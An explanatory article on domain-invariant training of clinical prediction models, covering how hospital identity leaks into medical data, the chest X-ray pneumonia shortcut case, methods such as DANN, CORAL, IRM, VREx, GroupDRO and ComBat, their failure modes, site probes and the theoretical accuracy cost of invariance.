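# Training clinical prediction models to ignore hospital identity: effects on accuracy at known and new hospitals

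## How hospital identity gets into a clinical model

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital records, such as blood results, vital signs or X-ray images, to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death during the stay or a diagnosis of pneumonia. Developers usually train the model on records from a few hospitals and want to use it at many others, where its accuracy tends to fall. This is partly because the records also contain clues to which hospital they came from, and the model can base its predictions on those clues. One response is to train the model so that the hospital can no longer be identified from its internal numbers. Whether this helps depends largely on why the hospitals differ.

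Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, trace the problem of models failing at new sites to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on data from elsewhere. Twenty years later, the diagnostic researcher Tim de Dombal doubted that a model built from one hospital's data could work at others, because surveys showed that disease prevalence and symptoms varied so much from place to place.

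### Training a model and scoring it

Most models in this literature are neural networks. A network first computes a representation, a list of numbers that condenses the patient's data, and a final step turns it into a risk. If the representation contains enough information to identify the hospital, the final step can use that information. Pooled training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), combines the records of all the training hospitals and adjusts the network to minimise its average error. This procedure does not penalise the network for using the hospital to predict risk.

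Internal accuracy is a model's performance on patients from the training hospitals whose data the developers held back from training. External accuracy is its performance at a hospital that supplied no training data. The usual measure of both is the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher risk than a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUROC does not measure calibration. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that, for example, 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. Halving every risk predicted by such a model would make its calibration badly wrong but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the ranking of patients would stay the same.

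Models usually lose a modest amount of accuracy on external data, but some lose much more. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed six studies of CT and MRI models and found a median AUROC drop of about 0.03. The worst case was a neck-fracture detector whose specificity (the share of patients without a fracture that it correctly clears) fell from 94% to 70% when it was tested on older trauma patients. The review also cites an earlier one of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter did worse by 0.10 or more.

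### How the data reveal the hospital

Hospital identity enters a clinical model most plainly through the scanner. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) took brain MRI scans of 331 people from six centres and shrank each scan to a block of 12 × 12 × 12 values, too coarse to show much anatomy. A simple classifier identified the centre from that block with a score of 0.95, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect; its score for the person's sex was 0.33. Differences in who was scanned do not seem to explain this. When Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features that neural networks computed from the scans, the centre score kept at least 95% of its value, though unrecorded habits such as head movement could still contribute. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports that a classifier identified which of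 four scanners had photographed a blood cell with a mean score of 0.990, even among cells of a single type. In *Biased data, biased AI*, networks identified which of more than 140 institutions had contributed a stained tissue slide with over 86% accuracy.

Ordinary health records reflect the hospital in other ways, beginning with the decision to order a test. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) found that for most of 272 common types of laboratory test, the presence and timing of an order predicted three-year survival regardless of the result. Ordering also varies between hospitals. In a 2014 study in *Critical Care Medicine*, Spence, Bell and Garland found that patients in teaching intensive care units had slightly more diagnostic tests after adjustment for other variables, and that teaching status mattered more to the number of tests than how abnormal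 the patient's physiology was.

Missing values then show the model which tests clinicians ordered. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation. If no clinician orders the test, there is no value to record, but most software needs a number in every cell, so analysts often enter a code such as −1. The resulting column shows exactly which patients had the test, so it reflects local practice as well as physiology.

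Coding habits can also reveal the hospital. Lasko and colleagues point out that two hospitals may both use LOINC, a standard list of identifiers for laboratory tests, and still file equivalent tests under different codes. Hospitals also differ in case mix, the kinds of patients they see. The University of Michigan's *Study showed some hospitals use intensive care 20 times more than others* reports that researchers interviewed almost 90 clinicians and staff at eight hospitals and concluded that whether a patient needs intensive care depends on the hospital. Differences in case mix can be extreme in research datasets. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third dataset.

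Even a small table of routine measurements can reveal which hospital a patient came from. In *Application of convex hull analysis for the evaluation of data heterogeneity*, Sharafutdinov, Bhat and colleagues (2022) studied intensive care patients who had spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator, 17,411 from three German hospitals and 7,683 from MIMIC-III, a public American database. They reduced each patient to 21 numbers, the medians of routine measurements over the first day, and trained four kinds of classifier to guess which of two hospitals a patient came from. The best kind reached an AUROC of at least 0.94 for every pair of hospitals, and above 0.99 whenever MIMIC was one of the pair. Some of the 21 numbers are ventilator settings that physicians choose, so the data also reflected treatment style. The way the researchers handled missing values may have raised the scores. They filled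 each gap with that hospital's own median, and a number that repeats exactly across many patients can identify their hospital.

The same study shows that a model can transfer well even when a classifier can tell the hospitals apart. Sharafutdinov and colleagues trained a model at each hospital to detect acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, and applied it at the others. One German hospital's model had an internal AUROC of 0.94, which fell by 0.26 on MIMIC, while the MIMIC model lost almost nothing in Germany. A classifier separates the two populations equally well in either case, so separability alone cannot explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to the range of patients, since the MIMIC patients spanned nearly the whole range of the German ones, but the German patients did not span the MIMIC range. Differences in how the two countries coded the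 syndrome may have contributed, since MIMIC's older coding system had no specific code for it.

### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known case of a model using hospital identity to make predictions. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, and the labelling there counted pneumonia as present even if a radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility.

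Zech and colleagues trained one network on Mount Sinai and NIH images together. Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out images from both hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana, but it was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone. The pooled figure is higher than either of its parts because it also compares images from different hospitals. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the others came from the NIH. In roughly 73% of random pairs of one pneumonia image and one other image, the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images are from the same hospital, and these ties count half. Ranking images by hospital alone should therefore give an AUROC of about 0.86, and when Zech and colleagues tested a model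 that did this, it scored 0.861.

So the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is mostly because 0.931 was inflated. The network ranked Indiana patients about as well as patients within either training hospital. It also did no worse there than networks trained on one hospital only (0.725 and 0.756). The Indiana set has 39 pneumonia images, so all of these comparisons are imprecise.

To isolate the mechanism, Zech and colleagues ran a second experiment with five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital. In every cohort 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied.

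| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Internal AUROC | External AUROC (Indiana) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network performed on test data from the training hospitals, but its performance in Indiana did not improve. Hospital identity was a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the outcome in the training hospitals only because of how their data arose. All four imbalanced cohorts also did worse in Indiana than the balanced one. This suggests that the network used the shortcut in place of some real signs of pneumonia in the images, but the confidence intervals overlap, so this remains uncertain.

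A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the frame to mark left and right helped, but cropping them out would not have hidden the hospital's identity. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Calibration was also poor when a model was applied at the other hospital. The slope relating observed to predicted risk, ideally 1, ranged from 0.047 for a Mount Sinai model applied at the NIH to 10.4 for an NIH model applied at Mount Sinai.

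### Why hospitals differ

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sort the mismatches between datasets into five types by asking which step in producing the data has changed. For the question of whether a model should know the hospital, three differences matter most: how hospitals measure patients, how common the outcome is, and how the same findings relate to the outcome. (A difference in ages or habits alone, which Castro and colleagues call population shift, does no harm in principle to a model that has learned the right relationship and has seen the full range of patients.)

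Hospital identity can enter a clinical model through measurement, for example through the make of an X-ray machine. The make has no effect on whether a patient has pneumonia, but it can help predict pneumonia because different machines are often used on different groups of patients. Without that association, a model would lose nothing by ignoring the make. Zech and colleagues found that a network could separate Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error, and that the two departments used equipment from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so the manufacturer was informative about a patient's risk.

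When an outcome is more common at some hospitals than at others, which the literature calls label shift, knowing the hospital helps a model estimate risk. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray is five times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. By Bayes' rule, seeing the shadow multiplies the odds of pneumonia by five. The risk is then about 72% at Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate is 34.2%, and about 6% at the NIH, where it is 1.2%. Both figures are correct for the same image, but a model that cannot tell the hospitals apart has to give the same risk at both. Making hospitals indistinguishable to a model can therefore reduce its accuracy under label shift.

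Differences in how findings relate to the outcome are harder to handle. If one hospital measures lactate in every patient who looks unwell, a missing lactate there is reassuring, but it means very little at a hospital that seldom orders the test. The relationship can differ even when disease works identically at two hospitals. In an example constructed by Shahin and colleagues, outcome rates at two such hospitals differ by 9.6 percentage points among patients with the same representation, because the representation has lost some detail and the hospitals' patients differ in that detail. Labels can also differ in meaning, as with Mount Sinai's broad definition of pneumonia, and Castro and colleagues see no clear fix for this other than relabelling.

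Lasko and colleagues conclude from this that removing whatever varies between hospitals could be disastrous for accuracy, since nearly everything in a health record reflects local practice. They argue that since radiologists ask who ordered a film and why, there is no reason to keep the same kind of knowledge from a model. Their argument rests on how records are produced, and they offer no experiment to support it. It is also strongest for hospitals the model already knows. A network that has learned Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate has learned nothing about the rate in Indiana, and may do harm there if the Indiana images resemble Mount Sinai's. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, saw a related pattern in intensive care models moved between Dresden and MIMIC-IV, a later version of the American database.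 The complex models, which can absorb more local detail, lost disproportionately more performance than the simple ones.

### New hospitals with and without data

How developers can handle these differences depends on what data they have from the new hospital. *Representation via Representations* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2020) describes a tumour model trained at research hospital A that does poorly at hospital B. Pooling data from A and B may help both, but there will always be a hospital C that contributed no data, perhaps a small one far from any research centre. Domain generalisation means predicting well at C without any data from C. In domain adaptation, developers have some of C's data, often records without outcomes.

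Even records without outcomes help a good deal. Developers can compare C's images with those from A and B and correct for a different scanner. If the disease looks the same at C as in training, they can also estimate how common it is there from the model's predictions and known error rates, then adjust the predicted risks to match. With no data from C, neither correction is possible. Deng and colleagues therefore start from the idea that a model prevented from using what is specific to each training hospital will have to rely on what they all share.

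## How training removes hospital identity

Methods that remove hospital identity add to the training objective a penalty that grows as the training hospitals differ more in some respect, which varies by method. Some penalize differences in the representation itself. Others allow those differences and penalize only differences in the risk that the same representation implies, or in how well the model performs.

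One notation covers nearly all of them. An encoder φ turns a patient's data x into the representation z = φ(x), and a predictor f turns z into a risk for the outcome y. The loss for one patient measures how far that risk was from what happened. For a yes-or-no outcome it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true result, so a 90% risk for a patient who has pneumonia costs 0.11 and a 50% risk costs 0.69. Let Rₖ be the average loss at hospital k, and Σₖ a sum over the training hospitals. Most methods minimise

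Σₖ Rₖ + λ × penalty

The penalty weight λ sets how strongly training enforces invariance relative to prediction. At λ = 0, the formula reduces to pooled training, except that it gives equal weight to each hospital rather than each patient.

Training lowers the total in many small steps. In each step, the software first runs a forward pass, which computes z, the risk and the loss. It then runs a backward pass, working back from the loss through the layers to find the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the total would rise if that weight increased. Finally, it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the total.

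### Making the representation look the same everywhere

The best-known method is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, attach a second network to the encoder's output. This domain adversary, a, receives z and guesses which hospital the patient came from. If Aₖ is the adversary's average loss at hospital k, the objective is

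min over φ and f, max over a: Σₖ Rₖ − λ Σₖ Aₖ

Because of the minus sign, maximising over a minimises the adversary's loss, so the adversary gets better at identifying the hospital. The encoder instead learns representations that make the adversary's loss large while keeping Rₖ small. If no possible adversary can beat guessing, z has the same distribution at every hospital, which is marginal invariance.

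Standard training software only minimises a loss, so Ganin and colleagues place a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes z on unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass. The adversary comes after the layer, so it receives the ordinary gradient and learns to identify the hospital. The encoder comes before the layer and receives the reversed gradient, so its updates make the hospital harder to identify.

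The value of λ can change the direction in which training moves an encoder weight. Suppose raising a weight increases the prediction loss at a rate of 0.3 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the combined gradient is 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25, so training lowers the weight, which improves prediction. With λ = 1, the gradient is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so training raises the weight, which hides the hospital better but makes predictions worse.

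In the 2015 updates, λ also multiplies the adversary's own learning steps, so a small λ makes the adversary learn slowly. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the earlier version of the method, the reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −λ, and a small λ does not slow the adversary's learning.

Ganin and colleagues built DANN for domain adaptation, but the adversary needs only the name of the hospital, so the method also works with several training hospitals and no data from the new one. Deng and colleagues use it this way. DANN is based on a theorem that, leaving out terms for sample size, bounds the error at a new hospital by the sum of three terms: the training error, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the training hospital from the new one, and a term that is small only if some single predictor does well at both. DANN lowers the first two but does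 not directly control the third.

An adversary has to learn which differences to look for. Two other penalties use a fixed formula, so there is no second network to train. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compare covariances:

penalty = ‖C₁ − C₂‖² / 4d²

Here d is how many numbers z contains, and Cₖ is the covariance matrix at hospital k, a d × d table showing how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. The double bars stand for the sum of squared differences between the two tables' entries. Suppose z has two numbers, each equally often +1 and −1 at both hospitals, but they always have the same sign at hospital A and opposite signs at hospital B. Each number on its own has the same distribution at both hospitals, but their covariance is +1 at A and −1 at B. That entry appears twice in each table, so the penalty is (2² + 2²) / 16 = 0.5.

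Covariances do not change if one hospital's scanner adds a constant to every value, so a penalty on covariances alone would not account for that difference. The version of CORAL in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), a benchmark of these methods, also matches the means. Training without the penalty can also push the covariances apart. In Sun and Saenko's experiment with two sources of photographs of office objects, the distance between covariances became at least 100 times larger without the penalty than with it.

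Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole distributions. It starts from a similarity score for pairs of patients, which is 1 when their representations are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For two hospitals,

MMD² = (average similarity within hospital 1) + (average similarity within hospital 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the hospitals)

If the two distributions are the same, patients resemble those at the other hospital as much as those at their own, and the total is zero. With a bell-shaped similarity function, the total is zero only if the distributions are the same. Other similarity functions can miss some differences. Sun and Saenko liken CORAL to MMD with a polynomial similarity function, which compares only a limited set of averages.

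### Making it look the same among patients with the same outcome

Marginal invariance gives every hospital the same average risk, which cannot be right for all of them under label shift. Class-conditional invariance avoids the problem by comparing like with like:

P₁(z | y) = P₂(z | y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) define the condition this way in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. They point out that when outcome rates differ between hospitals, a perfect predictor still satisfies this condition but not marginal invariance.

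To make the distribution of z the same at every hospital among patients with the same outcome y, developers give the adversary y along with z. In Zech and colleagues' data, an adversary that sees y = 1 can guess Mount Sinai and will usually be right. Changing the encoder can't prevent this, because y is a fact about the patient. Training can remove only the information about the hospital that z adds to y, and when z adds none, the distributions match.

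This works only with the true outcome. When one hospital has no outcomes, the conditional domain-adversarial network (CDAN) uses the model's own predictions. It multiplies each predicted probability by each number in z, so predictions of 0.8 and 0.2 and a representation of (3, 1) give the adversary (2.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2). But the predictions are calculated from z and add no information to it, so the encoder can defeat the adversary only by giving z the same distribution at every hospital. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore extend the proof that DANN fails when outcome rates differ to cover CDAN as well.

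Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, train a model on patient records with a hospital adversary and write that this approximately enforces class-conditional invariance. Their adversary receives only the representation, so it enforces marginal invariance instead.

### Making it imply the same risk

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) seeks predictor invariance, meaning a representation z for which the same predictor is optimal at every hospital. For the usual losses, this means that patients with the same z have the same average outcome wherever they are treated. The distribution of z can still differ between hospitals.

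"Invariant Risk Minimization" gives an example in which a quantity y is its cause x₁ plus random noise, and a consequence x₂ is y plus more noise. The variance of x₁ and of the noise in y is 10 in one dataset and 20 in the other. A regression of y on x₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both datasets. A regression on both variables gives x₂ a weight of 0.91 in one dataset and 0.95 in the other, so the best rule that uses x₂ differs between them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore keeps x₁ and discards x₂. An adversary would penalise x₁ because its variance differs between the datasets.

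Stated formally, IRM is a problem on two levels:

minimise Σₖ Rₖ(φ, f) over φ and f, provided that f also minimises Rₖ(φ, ·) at every hospital k

To check the condition for any one encoder, the software would have to train the best predictor for each hospital. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) calls the problem highly non-convex, which means that step-by-step training can settle on poor solutions. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a version they call IRMv1. The model outputs a single score for each patient, a dummy predictor multiplies that score by w, and w stays fixed at 1:

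minimise Σₖ [ Rₖ + λ (dRₖ/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative dRₖ/dw shows whether hospital k's loss would fall if all its scores were scaled up or down slightly. If the derivative is zero at every hospital, such rescaling would not reduce the loss at any of them.

Suppose every patient has a score of 1, which the logistic function converts to a risk of 73%, and 83% of the patients at hospital A have pneumonia but only 63% at hospital B. With the logarithmic loss, the derivative is the average of (predicted risk − outcome) × score, which is (0.73 − 0.83) × 1 = −0.10 at A and +0.10 at B. If the hospitals are the same size, these derivatives cancel and pooled training leaves the scores as they are. The IRMv1 penalty squares each hospital's derivative before adding them, so they do not cancel and the penalty is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

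Arjovsky and colleagues fix w because training could otherwise shrink the penalty towards zero by making the scores smaller and w larger, without changing any predictions. They also explain why a more obvious penalty, the distance between the hospitals' best predictors, works badly. As the encoder shrinks an unstable feature, each hospital's best predictor compensates by giving that feature a larger weight. The distance therefore grows as the feature approaches zero and drops suddenly only when the feature is exactly zero, so small steps lead training away from the solution. Zhang and Li's model nevertheless adds a penalty of this kind to its adversary.

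### Making the losses equal

It is also possible to ignore the representation and look only at the losses. VREx, the method of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), penalises the variance of the hospitals' losses:

minimise Σₖ Rₖ + λ Var(R₁, R₂, …)

The idea is that a shortcut that is more reliable at some hospitals than at others makes the losses unequal, so equalising the losses should discourage the model from using it. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises only the largest loss, max(R₁, R₂, …), and has no λ. The table compares two models at three hospitals. For model 1, the mean loss is 0.40, the squared distances from it are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09, and their average, the variance, is 0.047.

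| | Losses at the three hospitals | Sum | Variance | VREx total, λ = 1 | VREx total, λ = 10 | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.047 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 0.70 |
| Model 2 | 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 | 1.35 | 0.0001 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.46 |

Model 1 has the lower loss under pooled training and under VREx with λ = 1. Model 2 has the lower loss under VREx with λ = 10 and under GroupDRO, although it does worse than model 1 at two of the three hospitals and better at the third.

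The VREx objective can also improve when a model gets worse. If model 1's loss at its best hospital rose from 0.20 to 0.30 and nothing else changed, the sum would rise to 1.30, but the variance would fall to 0.036, so at λ = 10 the total would drop from 1.67 to 1.66. This is partly intended, because giving up a shortcut raises the training loss. But *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish a hospital where the model has learned too little from one where the outcome is harder to predict, and so can force equally bad predictions everywhere.

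Differences in outcome rates have this effect too. A model that ignored the X-rays and gave every Mount Sinai patient that hospital's pneumonia rate, 34.2%, as their risk would have a loss of 0.64 there. A model that did the same at the NIH, where the rate is 1.2%, would have a loss of 0.07. To make the two losses equal, VREx would have to greatly improve the Mount Sinai predictions or make the NIH ones much worse.

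*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard way to train with GroupDRO. Each hospital starts with an equal weight. At each training step, the software multiplies each weight by the exponential of a small constant times that hospital's loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and scales each hospital's gradient by its weight. With a constant of 1, model 1's losses would change the weights from a third each to 0.27, 0.29 and 0.44. The hospital with the largest loss therefore gets more and more weight until its loss is no longer the largest.

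GroupDRO removes hospital identity only indirectly. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, its solution is also a point where training on some weighted average of the hospitals' losses could stop. They conclude that if training on weighted averages never finds an invariant relationship, GroupDRO cannot find it either. GroupDRO does not discourage a model from using a shortcut that helps at every training hospital.

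Large networks cause a further problem because they can fit their training data almost perfectly, which brings even the worst hospital's loss close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare. Pooled training and GroupDRO both had an accuracy of 41.1% on the worst-scoring combination of sex and hair colour. With a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the networks from fitting the data perfectly, GroupDRO reached 86.7% and pooled training 37.8%. VREx must have the same problem, since losses that are all close to zero have almost no variance.

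### Correcting features after they are computed

ComBat leaves the training objective alone and corrects the finished features. Statisticians developed it for gene-expression data, where laboratories process samples in batches that differ for technical reasons. It assumes that each hospital shifts each feature by a constant and stretches it by a factor:

feature = overall mean + effects of age, sex and so on + hospital's shift + hospital's scale × patient's own deviation

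ComBat first estimates the overall mean and the effects of known characteristics by regression. It then estimates a shift and a scale for every feature at every hospital. Estimates from a small hospital are unreliable, so ComBat pulls them towards the average across all features at that hospital. Finally, it subtracts the shift, divides by the scale and adds back the overall mean and the effects of known characteristics. Suppose a feature has a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 4 at one hospital, and 12 and 3 overall. Without the adjustment for small samples, a patient there with a value of 18 is one standard deviation above the hospital's mean and gets a corrected value of 15.

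ComBat adjusts each feature separately. In the example with two numbers whose signs agree at A and disagree at B, each number already has the same mean and spread at both hospitals, so ComBat would change nothing and a model could still identify the hospital perfectly. ComBat also needs data from patients at a new hospital to estimate that hospital's shift and scale, but not their outcomes.

If sicker patients have higher values and one hospital has more of them, part of that hospital's estimated shift reflects illness. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) warns that correcting features can remove the signal for the outcome whenever outcome and site are correlated. Analysts can preserve that signal by including the outcome among the known characteristics, but they don't know a new patient's outcome when the model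 makes its prediction.

### How the training breaks

An adversary can fail to identify the hospital even when the encoder's output still contains that information. If the adversary is a linear classifier, for example, the encoder can represent the hospital by whether two numbers have the same sign, which a linear classifier cannot detect. For this reason, Ganin and colleagues' theory requires the adversary to be at least as flexible as the part of the network that predicts the outcome.

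A flexible adversary can also fall behind because the representation it learns from changes at every training step. It may be at chance only because the information is now encoded differently. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text classifiers with an adversary that tried to identify the writer's demographic group. The adversary ended at chance, but a new classifier trained on the finished representations identified the group substantially better than chance. The result held across several tasks, datasets and demographic traits, and they advise against relying on adversarial training to produce an invariant representation.

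*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same for networks that predict age. A simple classifier recovered much of the information that adversarial training was meant to remove, though in most cases it recovered less as the adversary's influence was increased. The paper's two explanations are that the adversary had too little capacity and that the unwanted attribute is linked to what the network has to predict. A stronger adversary cannot fix the second problem, which usually arises when outcome rates differ between hospitals.

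Training may also fail to converge. With two hospitals, an adversary that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because reversing its answers gives every patient's hospital. So if the encoder makes each hospital's patients look like the other's, instead of making the two groups indistinguishable, it has not removed hospital identity. The adversary then relearns which hospital is which, the encoder swaps them again, and this cycle can repeat.

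The adversary's gradient can be too large or too small. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), on speech synthesis, describes how a single unusual example can produce a gradient large enough to destabilise training. The usual remedy is to cap the gradient. If hospitals are very easy to tell apart, the adversary soon predicts the correct hospital with near certainty, so its loss is near zero and hardly any gradient reaches the encoder. Ganin and colleagues mention this risk for the early stages of training, and it is realistic for X-rays, since Zech and colleagues' network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of images.

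IRMv1 can also oscillate, even though it has no adversary. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) shows that, for a single patient, IRMv1's gradient equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by a coefficient that can become negative. Training may then alternate between improving and worsening the prediction for the same patient.

If λ is too large, the representation collapses and becomes identical for every patient. Such a representation satisfies all the conditions above because it has the same distribution at every hospital, both overall and among patients with the same outcome. Only the prediction loss rules it out. In IRMv1, giving every patient a score of 0, which means a 50% risk, makes every derivative zero whatever the outcomes are. In VREx, the same model has a loss of 0.69 at every hospital, which gives a total of 2.08 and no variance. At λ = 20, model 1 in the table has a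 total of 2.13, so VREx would rank it below the model that gives everyone a 50% risk, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

No formula gives the right λ. Sun and Saenko chose λ so that the prediction loss and the penalty were about equal at the end of training. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compares two better-grounded methods, which test each setting on either held-out patients from the training hospitals or patients from another hospital set aside from training. Testing on patients from the training hospitals will tend to favour a small λ, because any shortcut that the penalty removes still works on them.

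The choice of tuning data can decide the result. In a standard test with coloured digits, colour predicts the answer in the training data, but the relationship reverses in the test data. With settings tuned on the test data, VREx scored 68.7%, IRM 66.9% and pooled training 17.1%. In the VREx paper's results on a benchmark that tunes on training data alone, all three averaged about 52% on the benchmark's version of the task.

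### Measuring what is left

An adversary's failure to predict the hospital is weak evidence that hospital information is gone, so researchers measure what remains with a site probe. They freeze the finished encoder, compute z for every patient and train a new classifier to predict the hospital from z. They must test this classifier on patients it was not trained on, because it can memorise the answers when representations are long and patients are few. The 2026 chest X-ray paper that warns about correcting features also finds that medical imaging studies often claim invariance without any such measurement.

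Ganin and colleagues use an early version, the proxy A-distance. It equals 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the probe's error rate, so it is 0 for a probe that is wrong half the time and 2 for one that is never wrong.

A probe's score means little without the chance level, which depends on the number and sizes of the hospitals. With four hospitals of equal size, guessing is right 25% of the time, but if one of them supplied 70% of the patients, always naming that hospital would be right 70% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates at each hospital, removes the effect of hospital size on the chance level. Deng and colleagues show that the best possible adversary's hit rates add up to 1 when the representations have identical distributions at all the hospitals, and to more than 1 otherwise. The chance level for balanced accuracy is therefore one divided by the number of hospitals.

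Zhang and Li trained on three hospitals and report that a linear probe identified the hospital for 72.1% of patients after ordinary training and 39.7% after invariance training. If the probe covered those three hospitals and they were equally large, chance would be 33.3%, so 39.7% is somewhat above it. If one hospital supplied 40% of the patients, always guessing that hospital would do about as well as the probe. Zhang and Li give no chance level, and they did not try a stronger probe.

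Even for balanced accuracy, a chance level of 50% is misleading when outcome rates differ between hospitals, because a probe can exceed it using the diagnosis alone. Suppose a probe is given only whether each patient truly has pneumonia, and predicts Mount Sinai for those who do and the NIH for the rest. It is right for 34.2% of Mount Sinai patients and 98.8% of NIH patients, a balanced accuracy of 66.5%. To avoid this, researchers can run the probe separately among patients with and without the outcome, or balance the data first. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) balances tissue-slide data for both disease and hospital, then trains one small network to predict the disease and another to predict the hospital.

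The type of probe matters as much as the chance level. In the example with two numbers whose signs agree at hospital A and disagree at B, logistic regression gives both numbers a weight of zero and scores 50%. A classifier that can compare the two signs identifies the hospital every time. A linear probe that scores at chance shows only that no linear rule works, so it is safer to use several kinds of probe. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026), a study of skin-lesion images, uses two linear classifiers and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It scores them by AUROC because one of its two datasets is about 2.2 times as large as the other. Always naming the larger dataset would give an accuracy of 69% but an AUROC of 0.5.

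A high probe score is also ambiguous. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that a probe picks up anything correlated with its target as well as the target itself. If one hospital treats older patients, a probe can identify it from signs of age in an X-ray, which a good pneumonia model may well need. The probe also cannot show whether the predictor uses the information it finds to compute risk. If the predictor doesn't use it, training that lowers the probe's score may change nothing at a new hospital.

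## What theory says invariance costs

Suppose 40% of patients at hospital A and 10% at hospital B are sick, and a model labels each patient as sick or well. If training has made the distribution of the model's output the same at both hospitals, the model labels the same share of patients as sick at each. Its error rates at the two hospitals then add up to at least 30 percentage points. If it labels 40% as sick, for example, it can be right about everyone at A but mislabels at least 30% of patients at B. If it labels 10% as sick, the reverse is true. If it labels 25% as sick, it mislabels at least 15% of patients at each hospital.

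This is because a hospital's error rate is at least the gap between its true share of sick patients and the share the model labels as sick. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general result:

error at A + error at B ≥ |share sick at A − share sick at B|

The proof was written for fairness between demographic groups, but it works for any two groups. It covers marginal invariance because predictions computed from z have the same distribution everywhere if z does. No network, training method or amount of data can bring an invariant model's error below this bound. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) shows a similar bound for numerical outcomes. If patients stay 8 days on average at one hospital and 5 at the other, an invariant model's average errors at the two hospitals add up to at least 3 days.

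Class-conditional invariance avoids this cost, because a model that is right about everyone satisfies it whatever the outcome rates.

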